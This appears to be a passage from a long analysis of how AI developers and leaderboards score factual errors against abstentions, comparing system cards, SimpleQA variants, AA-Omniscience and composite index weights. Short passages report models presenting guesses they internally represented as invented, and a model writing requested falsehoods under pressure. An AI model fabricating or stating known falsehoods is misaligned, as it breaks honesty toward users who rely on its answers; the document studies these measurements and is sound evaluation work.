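| GPT-5 Mini | 59.6 | o4-mini | 5.7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 64.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 64.5 | OpenAI o3 | 32.4 | 50 |

Claude Opus 4 would very likely pass o4-mini, and would also pass Gemini 2.5 Flash if it guessed anywhere near as well as Claude Opus 4.5. It would almost certainly not catch o3. GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini are too close to rank on these figures, though GPT-5 Mini overtook o4-mini when Kalai and colleagues told both to guess on the original SimpleQA.

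Telling a small model to guess can raise its score by a large proportion. When Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 nano on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, the model answered 10.8% of the questions correctly and 31.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 57.8%. If it guessed as well as GPT-5-mini, an instruction to guess would raise its accuracy by about half, to about 16%, without any change to the model itself.

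### What the new scores leave out

Once a model answers every question, its errors are simply the questions it did not get right. The penalized score then depends on accuracy, A, and the penalty, L, alone:

A − L(1 − A) = (1 + L)A − L.

When a model never abstains, its penalized score rises with its accuracy whatever the penalty for wrong answers, so every penalty gives the same ranking. The F-score then equals accuracy. With 1% abstention, the two are still close, and a model with 50% accuracy has an F-score of about 50.3%. Epoch AI's preference for accuracy, the simpler measure, therefore makes almost no difference to its current results.

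The metrics agree because the instruction suppresses abstention, which they score differently. If Model C's developer retrained it to guess by default rather than abstain, someone asking it the 100 questions in the earlier example would get 62 wrong answers instead of three. Under Epoch AI's method, the model would score 38% both before and after the retraining.

On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have far lower hallucination rates than Gemini 3.1 Pro had in March, though on a revised set of questions. A developer could make an improvement like this without changing its model's score on Epoch AI's test.

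The retired scores measured how often someone who simply asked the question would get the right answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that was at most 18% of the time, and people who do not know to ask for a guess still encounter its cautious behavior. Whether the model is too cautious depends on how many of the declined questions it could have answered, which neither the old score nor the new one measures by itself.

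*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of models that answer using retrieved documents, gives reason to doubt that accuracy is even a rough guide to how well a model recognizes gaps in its knowledge. Among 20 models with published weights, larger ones tended to answer more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation between size and the rate of correct abstention was −0.24 and not statistically significant. Newer models were no better at abstaining either, with a correlation of −0.16 between release month and correct abstention across 27 models.

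*DeclineCraft* tested too few models to rule out a modest relationship, and declining when a document lacks the answer may require different abilities from declining when the model's memory lacks it. But the results don't support inferring from a higher accuracy score that a model is better at abstaining.

### An open rubric with only one penalty

Epoch AI tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty, which amounts to an open rubric with a penalty of zero. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggested nearly the same instruction for a confidence target of zero, but theirs asks the model to guess as if taking an exam, while Epoch AI's says that this is not a test.

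The instruction therefore partly answers their objection to plain accuracy, since a model that is cautious by default loses nothing if it guesses when told to. With the instruction, Epoch AI's test gives developers no reason to train their models to be either less or more cautious.

A zero penalty is also the easiest rule for a model to follow, because the model only has to answer. At a threshold of 75%, it has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that with the threshold in the prompt, which many models do badly. The fall in abstention to under 1% therefore shows that models can guess when asked, but it does not show whether they can follow a stricter rule.

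Other researchers use stated payoffs to encourage abstention. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tell the model the payoffs for answering and abstaining, ask for its confidence, and add guidance on how it should behave. They want it to abstain when it is likely to be wrong but still give the answers it would get right. Kalai and colleagues ran their open rubric at higher penalties as well as at zero, so their results cover both knowledge and restraint, while Epoch AI's cover only knowledge.

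An evaluation that forces models to guess can be followed by a second measurement on the same questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues first had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an option to abstain. They could then check whether a model declined the questions on which it had been least confident or was reacting to something else, such as the topic or how easily a search would find the relevant facts.

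Epoch AI could make a similar comparison, because its trial tested the same 12 models with the bare question and then with the instruction added. It could count how many of the questions each model declined in the first run were answered correctly in the second, and how many incorrectly. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined 82% of the questions, these counts would show whether declining mostly prevented errors or mostly withheld correct answers.

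## What developers report when they release a model

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test every company's models in the same way. Developers also test their own models before release, and each decides what to measure and publish. They publish the results in launch announcements and in system cards, which are longer documents about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic reports the net score in its 2026 cards, and in those from July and September it also reports errors and abstentions separately. OpenAI published the shares of correct and wrong answers in its GPT-5 card in 2025, but the hallucination tests in its GPT-6 Astra card count only errors. Google and DeepSeek have reported only accuracy.

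### Anthropic's main measure of honesty

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the net score as "a primary metric" in its chapter on honesty. Anthropic chose the score because it rewards a model for abstaining instead of guessing, and because Anthropic wants an honest model to recognize when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues cite the card for this measure in their *Nature* paper.

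The company tested its models on four sets of closed-book questions and graded each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain:

- 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people;
- SimpleQA Verified;
- AA-Omniscience;
- part of ECLeKTic, a Google dataset in 12 languages.

Google based ECLeKTic on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, then translated the questions into several others. Anthropic used only the questions in their original language, so its version tests whether a model knows a fact from, for example, a Hebrew article, but not whether it can recall that fact when asked in French.

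The February charts show the correct rate and the net score. Readers can work out the other two shares from this pair. If c is the share correct and N the net score, then

errors = c − N, and abstentions = 1 − 2c + N.

Opus 4.6 had the highest net scores in Anthropic's comparison when it used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. A setting that encouraged even more reasoning increased the number of correct answers but increased errors by more, so the net score fell. On ECLeKTic, this setting had the highest correct rate but a slightly lower net score, so a developer would have picked it only if choosing by accuracy.

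Anthropic interprets the higher net scores as evidence of better calibration, meaning that the model is better at judging when it is likely to be right. But a net score can also rise because a model knows more. For example, a model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 75 right has a net score of 0.50, while a model that answers 45 correctly and declines the other 55 scores only 0.45. To tell whether a model has become better at recognizing gaps in its knowledge, a reader also needs the error and abstention shares, and ideally the results of a run in which the model had to guess.

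The chapter includes two other tests, both of honesty in conversation. In the first, crowdworkers tried to get the models to make false statements, and raters compared the responses with those of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking won most often, but Anthropic cautions that this test allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, while the others in the chapter allowed 16,000.

The second test used invented concepts and nonexistent research. Anthropic asked about each one directly ("Does X exist?") and then in a way that took it for granted ("How is X typically applied?"). It counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the concept when asked directly but answered the second question as if the concept were real. Both Opus models scored above 96%, which left little room to measure further improvement. The test includes questions that a model should reject, which closed-book benchmarks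 usually leave out.

### From four benchmarks to one

Anthropic kept the net score after February but changed the tests used to calculate it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, evaluates factual hallucinations as part of the model's behavior. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to that card, reports that Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of 100Q-Hard correctly, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. That is about one and a half times as many, though the guide describes it as nearly double. The accompanying chart shows the shares of correct, unsure and incorrect answers.

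By July the factual test used only one benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, as does the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. Both cards have one chart of net scores and another that divides responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions. These charts are more informative than accuracy alone, but a single benchmark covers fewer kinds of question than several would.

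Using one public benchmark makes the results easier for outsiders to check, but it leaves out the multilingual questions and the internal set, which outsiders could not see. Public questions can also end up in training data, and a model that has memorized the answers will have a higher net score without being any better at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

The tests also moved to a different chapter. The February card gave honesty its own chapter, while the July and September cards include it in the alignment assessment, the chapter on whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review of the November card, again covers honesty under the alignment assessment. The capabilities chapters of the February, July and September cards have no section on closed-book factual questions, so someone who reads only those chapters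 would miss both the net score and the accuracy behind it.

### Opus 5 gives more right answers and more wrong ones

Claude Opus 5 had a higher net score (0.49) than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, but a lower one than the two Mythos models in the comparison. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate 6% higher. These figures are probably percentage points, since the accompanying chart shows shares of all responses. If so, Opus 5 gave 11 more correct answers and 6 more wrong answers per hundred questions, and abstained on 17 fewer.

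The net score therefore rose by five points, from about 0.44 to 0.49. At other penalties, the comparison comes out differently:

| Error penalty L | Break-even confidence | Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8, in points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 75% | −7 |
| 9 | 90% | −43 |

The two models tie when each wrong answer loses 11/6 points, or about 1.8. About 65% of Opus 5's additional answers were right, which is enough to raise its score when an error loses one point but not when it loses three. A user who can check the answers may prefer Opus 5, but one who will act on them without checking may be better off with Opus 4.8, at least for questions like these.

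If Anthropic instead meant relative increases, Opus 5 looks better. With a net score of 0.49, Opus 5 answered at most 25.5% of the questions wrongly, because correct answers and errors cannot add up to more than 100%. A relative increase of 6% would add at most about 1.4 errors per hundred questions, and Opus 5 would score higher than Opus 4.8 at any penalty per error up to about 5. On either reading, Opus 4.8's net score was about 0.43 or 0.44.

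In the card's executive summary, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as the more accurate of the two models but also slightly more prone to making up facts. Either accuracy or the net score alone would have made Opus 5 look like a plain improvement. The increase in errors is visible only because the card also includes the breakdown.

### Mythos 5.1 and a small fall in the net score

The September card shows a similar change with a different effect on the score. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57, which is slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the error bars, and higher than that of every other Claude model in the comparison.

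The net score fell, so Mythos 5.1 must have added more errors than correct answers. It scores higher than Mythos 5 on accuracy, slightly lower when each error subtracts one point, and lower still at larger penalties. The next table compares the two upgrades, treating the Opus 5 figures as percentage points.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher | Higher |
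| Errors, share of all questions | Higher | Higher |
| Abstentions | Lower | Lower |
| Net score | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Correct given attempted | Lower | Lower |
| Hallucination rate (errors divided by all responses that were not correct) | Higher | Higher |

The last two rows follow from the others. Opus 5 was right on at least 74.5% of the questions it attempted, because a lower percentage would be incompatible with its net score of 0.49. Only about 65% of its additional answers were right, so they must have lowered that percentage. For Mythos 5.1 the minimum is 78.5%, and fewer than half of its additional answers were right. Both models' hallucination rates rose because errors increased while the number of questions without a correct answer fell.

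Both upgrades thus increased the number of correct answers but lowered the share of attempted answers that were correct. Whether that is progress depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With the one-point penalty Anthropic chose, one upgrade counts as an improvement and the other as a decline.

The small drop in Mythos 5.1's score could easily be due to chance. Artificial Analysis had published 600 questions by then. If Anthropic used all of them once, the 95% margin of error on a net score of 0.57 would be between four and seven points, depending on how often the model abstained. Comparing two models on the same questions is usually more precise, because the questions are equally hard for both tests, but a difference of a point or two would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

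### Two net scores for the same model

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its honesty tests on Mythos 5.1, while Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1.

Anthropic and Artificial Analysis agree on the direction of the change. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 gave about two more correct answers and two more wrong answers per hundred questions than Fable 5, and that both models had the same index score. But the two organizations' scores are far apart. Anthropic reported 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, which would be 57 on the scale of the Artificial Analysis index, while Fable 5.1 scored 43 on that index.

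This 14-point gap is about twice the largest margin of error for 600 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in drawing the sample. Several other causes are possible:

- The public questions may have been easier than the private ones.
- The model may have seen some of the public questions, or pages discussing them, in training.
- The graders, prompts or reasoning settings may have differed.
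- Fable's safeguards may have blocked some questions or passed them to a weaker model.

The published figures are not enough to separate these causes. Artificial Analysis found that average scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 of the benchmark differed by only 0.2 points, but it used a new public sample, released after Anthropic's September card. Scores from the two organizations should not be ranked together. Anthropic's figures are better suited to comparing Claude models with each other, provided Anthropic tested them in the same way.

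The gap also affects how much the model appears to guess. A net score of 0.57 means that at most 21.5% of questions were answered wrongly, while Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of all questions wrongly. Anyone who used Anthropic's card to predict the model's performance on the full benchmark would therefore have expected too few errors.

### Errors the model may have been able to avoid

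A model can answer wrongly because it has a false belief or because it presents a guess as knowledge. Only the second is a failure to abstain, but the graders of closed-book benchmarks label both as errors. In the executive summary of its July card, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of, which is some evidence that the model makes the second kind of error.

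Part of the evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator use it on transcripts that Anthropic's monitors had flagged as concerning. The investigator looked for places where the internal activity seemed to conflict with the model's stated reasoning or to contain more than the model wrote. One recurring theme was what Anthropic calls fabrication awareness, in which the model invented facts and its internal activity represented them as invented.

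If that is right, the model had the information it needed to abstain and did not use it. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating that models would score better if they followed their own stated confidence. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show how often this happens. The transcripts were a selected group, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, and the translations could be inaccurate.

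Opus 5 was much more careful with unfamiliar computer commands than with closed-book questions. In the command test, a simulated teammate suggests a command that would not work, then asks the model to do something similar. A careful model reads the documentation before it runs anything that might change the system. Opus 5 scored higher than any earlier Claude model and came close to the maximum. The model can look up the answer in this test, while on a closed-book question it can only abstain or rely on memory, which helps explain the difference.

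Another test in the July card has the same weakness as a factual benchmark that a program can win by never answering. Anthropic gave models confusing evidence about a failing computer job and checked whether they took a healthy machine out of service. In every problem, the right decision is to leave things alone. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, which Anthropic attributes to its general hesitancy to act, not to more thorough investigation. Adding cases where the model should act would distinguish good judgment from caution, just as counting correct answers distinguishes a careful model from one that declines every question.

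Anthropic also uses the MASK benchmark, which first elicits a model's belief and then pressures the model to say otherwise. The score is the share of prompts on which the model does not contradict its belief. A model can therefore score well even when its beliefs are false, and avoiding the question does not count as a lie. Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more readily followed system prompts that asked it to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Before doing so, it noted in its reasoning that the claims were false and judged them fairly harmless.

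These lies have little to do with the errors on AA-Omniscience, where nobody asks the model to say something false. The September card also uses the word "hallucination" in two senses. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less than earlier models in its automated behavioral audit, in which other models test it in thousands of simulated situations. That finding mainly concerns what the audit calls input hallucination, where a model misrepresents a file, a tool's output or something the user wrote. On closed-book questions, Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5. Both results can be true, but a summary that quoted only the audit result would suggest that the model had become more reliable about facts in general.

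### OpenAI moves from question sets to conversations

OpenAI created SimpleQA with separate labels for errors and abstentions, and for a time its release documents also distinguished between the two. Kalai and colleagues took the shares of correct and wrong answers for their first comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. Readers could use those shares to calculate how often each model had declined to answer.

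OpenAI's later cards also measure errors in responses to typical ChatGPT requests. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports that the GPT-5.2 card lists 0.8% of that model's claims as incorrect, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5. The share of responses with at least one major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2 and 7.3% for GPT-5. This second rate is higher because a response can contain many claims, and a major error in any of them counts against the whole response. Neither rate is comparable with the share of wrong answers on a set of single-fact questions.

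OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, goes further in this direction. Its hallucinations section has no closed-book benchmark. OpenAI took conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, removed identifying details, and had the new model respond. It reports two measures:

1. the share of responses that contain any factual error;
2. the share that repeat the particular error the user flagged.

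GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at the lowest reasoning settings.

The two measures complement each other, because a model could avoid repeating a flagged mistake by making a different one, which the first measure would count. But neither measure separates correct answers from abstentions. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 flagged questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, while another answers 30 correctly and 5 incorrectly and declines 65. The first model's error rate is 20% and the second's is 5%, and a model that declined all 100 would have an error rate of 0%.

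Declining to answer can never raise a model's error rate, just as guessing can never lower its accuracy. OpenAI's results do not show how much of Astra's improvement comes from knowing more, reasoning better or leaving out doubtful claims. All three may be welcome to someone worried about false information, but a model that withholds useful answers would have an equally good error rate.

The choice of conversations also makes older models look worse. Two models might each make mistakes in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If a developer builds a test from the first model's mistakes, the first will fail most of it and the second only about 10%, so the second will look far better even though the two are equally reliable. OpenAI doesn't specify in the section which earlier models the flagged conversations came from, so it's unclear how much this affects the comparison with GPT-5.6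 Sol. SimpleQA had a related bias because its question writers kept questions that versions of GPT-4 had answered incorrectly.

OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations are especially likely to produce hallucinations. But users can only flag errors they notice, so the sample probably contains few convincing mistakes on subjects they know little about. A benchmark with reference answers catches these mistakes.

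The method has advantages over SimpleQA. The questions come from people who wanted the answer, and the responses can be long and contain many claims, as in everyday use. Ideally, the report would also include how many of the flagged questions the model answered correctly and how many it declined to answer. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and a net score for GPT-6 Astra, but on closed-book questions instead of conversations.

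A separate test in the Astra card covers a simpler kind of admission, whether a model says that it lacked a tool. OpenAI gave the models a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final message acknowledged this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the acknowledgment about ten times as often as Astra. Astra's better result on this test does not establish that it is better at recognizing when it doesn't know a fact.

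### The ordering in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI trains its models on examples of how to apply these rules.

The penalized score follows this order at any penalty above zero. Other measures follow only part of it:

| Measure | Correct answer better than abstaining? | Abstaining better than an error? |
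|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No, they count the same |
| Error rate | No, they count the same | Yes |
| Net score | Yes | Yes |

The GPT-5 card reports accuracy and the error rate, which together are enough to apply the full ordering, in which a correct answer is better than an abstention and an abstention is better than a wrong answer. The measures in the hallucinations section of the GPT-6 Astra card cover only the second half, the preference for abstentions over wrong answers. To check whether a model follows the whole ordering, a developer would also have to count correct answers and abstentions.

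OpenAI's Model Spec ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, but this order does not always settle which of two models is better. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5 gives 11 more correct answers than its Opus 4.8 but also makes six more errors. Deciding whether the additional correct answers make up for the additional errors requires a penalty for each error.

OpenAI does adjust scores elsewhere in the Astra card to remove an incentive for longer answers. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' medical questions, longer responses can score higher because they have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's responses averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

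The models are not told about this deduction, so it is a closed rubric for length, in the *Nature* paper's terms. The reasoning behind it also applies to guessing, which can raise accuracy without making a model more useful. The size of the deduction varies between versions of HealthBench, from 0.20 to 3.92 points per 500 characters. Although an exact number was difficult to choose, OpenAI published an adjusted score, and it printed the unadjusted score alongside so that readers could judge the effect. A developer could likewise report scores with and without an error penalty.

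### Google and DeepSeek report accuracy

Google included SimpleQA Verified in its launch table for Gemini 3 in November 2025, alongside tests of other capabilities, which gave closed-book knowledge a more prominent place than it has in Anthropic's cards. However, Google's FACTS announcement the following month describes the model's 72.1% on the benchmark as accuracy, which does not separate wrong answers from abstentions in the other 27.9%.

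Gemini 3 Pro's net score would have been 0.72 if it had declined every question it did not get right, and 0.44 if it had answered all of those questions incorrectly. Its actual score was probably closer to 0.44, because it declined only about 1% of the original SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues tested it. A launch table of this kind would also not show the fall in errors from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro on AA-Omniscience, or the low hallucination rates of Google's Gemini 4 models.

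Google's own researchers had provided a better alternative to accuracy, the F-score. Reporting accuracy instead makes little difference for a model that answers almost every question, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but it disadvantages models that often decline to answer, as Claude Opus 4 did.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also reports only accuracy on SimpleQA Verified in its DeepSeek-V4 technical report, which compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 and others. Anthropic had published a chart of Opus 4.6's correct rate and net score on the same benchmark, so readers can estimate that model's error rate but not DeepSeek-V4's.

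Developers may reasonably prefer accuracy in such a table because it is the most familiar measure and most of the neighboring rows use it. Accuracy also favors a model that always answers over one that abstains. Adding a column for errors would remove this advantage without changing how anyone runs the test, since the SimpleQA Verified grader already labels abstentions separately.

The next table compares the metrics reported in the release documents and where the results appear. It leaves out xAI and Meta and includes only one Chinese developer, so it doesn't cover the whole industry.

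| Developer | Document | Date | Factuality measure | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 system card | August 2025 | Shares of correct and wrong answers on SimpleQA | System card |
| Google | Gemini 3 launch table | November 2025 | Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified | Headline table |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 system card | February 2026 | Correct rate and net score on four benchmarks | Honesty chapter |
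| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview system card | April 2026 | Shares of correct, unsure and incorrect answers, including on 100Q-Hard | Behavior evaluations |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 technical report | Mid-2026 | Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified | Table of benchmark results |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 system card | July 2026 | Net score and all three shares on public AA-Omniscience questions | Alignment assessment and executive summary |
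| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | September 2026 | Net score and all three shares on public AA-Omniscience questions | Alignment assessment and executive summary |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra system card | September 2026 | Rates of any error and of repeated errors in flagged conversations | Hallucinations section |

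## How far leaderboards adopted separate counts

A leaderboard ranks many companies' models by one score, so its rules affect more models than any single developer's release documents do. For their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues checked how four influential leaderboards scored the reply "I don't know". Only one of their ten different evaluations gave it even minimal credit. Since then, one major composite ranking has begun to count errors and abstentions separately, but in a component that makes up only 5% of the total score.

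### Ten evaluations in mid-2025

Two of the leaderboards averaged results from existing tests. HELM Capabilities, from Stanford University, combined five tests. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered openly available models, combined six, three of which HELM also used. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test.

| Type of evaluation | Tests | What "I don't know" earns |
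|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Nothing |
| Answer checked against a reference | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam | Nothing |
| Reasoning puzzles | BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Nothing |
| Following detailed instructions | IFEval | Almost certainly nothing |
| Fixing software bugs | SWE-bench | Nothing, the same as a fix that fails |
| Replying to real users' requests | WildBench | Probably 3 or 4 out of 10 |

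WildBench uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale. A response that makes no sense gets 1 or 2, one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Admitting ignorance probably gets 3 or 4, less than a reasonable-looking answer with invented facts, so even here a model usually scores higher by guessing.

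Some HELM tests outside its main leaderboard reward "I don't know". One question in its safety tests describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell. The question tests for prejudice, and because nobody could answer it from the information given, it doesn't show whether a model can recognize a gap in its own knowledge.

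Some of these leaderboards and tests have since lost influence. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its composite index in January 2026 and GPQA in September. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, still has a section on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

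SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam have lasted better. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic regained the lead in coding in November 2025 with a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test. New models are still tested on Humanity's Last Exam, and a revised version is part of the Artificial Analysis index. Both tests give a declined question the same score as a wrong answer.

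### A twentieth of the Intelligence Index

The clearest change since the survey is in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine or ten evaluations. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of the index. AA-Omniscience's own ranking uses the net score, but the index includes accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) as separate components.

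| Version | Released | Weight of accuracy | Weight of non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, the benchmark's total share grew from 12.5% to 15%, while the part that distinguishes errors from abstentions shrank from 6.25% to 5%. Version 5.0.1, released in November, kept the 4.1 weights. The 4.0 weights come from VentureBeat, and the 4.1 weights from an announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026).

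Writing accuracy A and the hallucination rate H as fractions, AA-Omniscience now contributes

10A + 5(1 − H)

points to a composite score out of 100. A model that gives a wrong answer whenever it lacks the right one has H = 1. If it declined all those questions instead, it would gain 5 points, the most that replacing errors with abstentions can add. Artificial Analysis puts the margin of error on the whole index at less than 1%, according to VentureBeat, so a gain of that size would stand out.

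It could also change the order at the top. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the leading scores in January as 51 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, against 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. If Gemini 3 Pro had matched Claude's rate with its accuracy unchanged, it would have gained 0.30 × 6.25, or about 1.9 points, and probably taken second place. It would have needed a rate of about 40% to catch GPT-5.2.

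The equal weights in version 4.0 favored abstention too strongly. A program that declined every question would have earned 6.25 points from AA-Omniscience. A model that guessed whenever it didn't know would have earned 6.25 times its accuracy, which is less unless it answered every question correctly. Under the weights used since June, the program that declines everything scores only as much as a guessing model with 50% accuracy. It would not have outranked any model overall under either set of weights, because it would score nothing on most of the other evaluations.

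The hallucination rate can even rise when a model learns something. The first column of figures below shows Claude Fable 5.2's December results from Artificial Analysis, per hundred questions. Suppose the model learned the answer to one question it now declines, or instead corrected one of its errors.

| | Now | One abstention becomes correct | One error becomes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 80 | 80 |
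| Errors | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Partial or declined | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 60% | 55% |
| Net score | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| Points added to the composite | 10.04 | 10.00 | 10.25 |

In the middle case, the model answers more questions correctly and makes no additional mistakes, yet its composite score falls. Turning a small share x of the questions from abstentions into correct answers adds 10x points by raising accuracy, but removes about 5xH/(1 − A) points by raising the hallucination rate. The score falls when H is more than twice 1 − A, which is possible only at accuracies above 50%. The net loss here is tiny, but it will grow as models improve unless their hallucination rates fall too. Putting the net score into the composite would avoid this loss.

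The composite also penalizes errors more heavily than the net score does, at least for the current leaders. Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4%, would need an accuracy of about 68% to match Claude Fable 5.2's net score, but only about 52% to match Claude Fable 5.2's contribution to the composite.

### The rest of the index

Most of the index's other components give no credit for abstaining. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, the grader for HLE-Diamond, the revised Humanity's Last Exam, marks each answer as correct or not. In the two Terminal-Bench evaluations, a model passes a task only if its work passes every test.

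AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, gives models long office projects. Part of its grading uses a checklist, and an item fails whether the required element is missing or materially wrong. A model can abandon a task and give a reason, but the instructions allow this only for impossible tasks: "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

AutomationBench-AA, with a weight of 5%, comes closest to penalizing errors. Models carry out office workflows in simulated business software, and each task has goals to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions the model must not disturb. A model that breaks a guardrail loses all credit for the task, so one that achieves 60% of the goals and stops scores higher than one that achieves 90% but breaks a guardrail. But a model that does nothing also scores zero, the same as one that breaks a guardrail.

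AA-Omniscience counts for more in some specialized rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes composites for individual professions. The finance and accounting composite gives 25% of its weight to business knowledge measured with AA-Omniscience.

### Humanity's Last Exam, FACTS and Epoch AI's index

Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the main one for the test, ranks models by accuracy. Scale also asks each model how confident it is and reports a calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The models listed second and third have accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% but calibration errors of 20 and 51. They share a rank because the ranking uses only accuracy, although Scale calls calibration error an important metric.

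A model that declines a question can score badly on both measures. Under the official grading prompt, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, the grader must record "None" when a response has no final answer, and "None" cannot match the reference. The grader must also record a confidence of 100 when the response gives no figure. A bare "I don't know" would therefore be recorded as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

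Google's FACTS suite counts abstentions separately, but not in its main ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by the FACTS Score, their average accuracy on four tasks. One task is closed-book, and the others test answers based on web searches, images and supplied documents.

The closed-book task, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers also report accuracy on attempted questions and a hedging rate, the share of questions that a model declines. GPT-5 hedged on 13.3% and answered 55.8% correctly, which leaves about 31% wrong and gives a net score (correct minus wrong) of about 25. OpenAI's older o3 ranks higher, with 57.1% correct. But o3 declined fewer than 1% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, and if it did the same here, its net score was about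 15.

The FACTS Score can also reward a model for guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked sixth with 51.3, behind o3 with 52.0, and its closed-book accuracy was 30.6%. When Kalai and colleagues told the same model to guess on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose by nine points. A similar rise on FACTS Parametric would add a quarter of that, about 2.3 points, to its FACTS Score, moving it past o3 and level with Grok 4 in fourth place.

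The image task also reports separate measures in its detailed results but combines them in its headline score. It checks whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts any, and Cheng and colleagues count a response as accurate only if it passes both checks. GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions more often than any of the other 14 models, but it ranked fifth on accuracy because it covered fewer of the facts than some rivals. A refusal would contradict nothing and cover nothing, so it would get the same accuracy score as a false answer.

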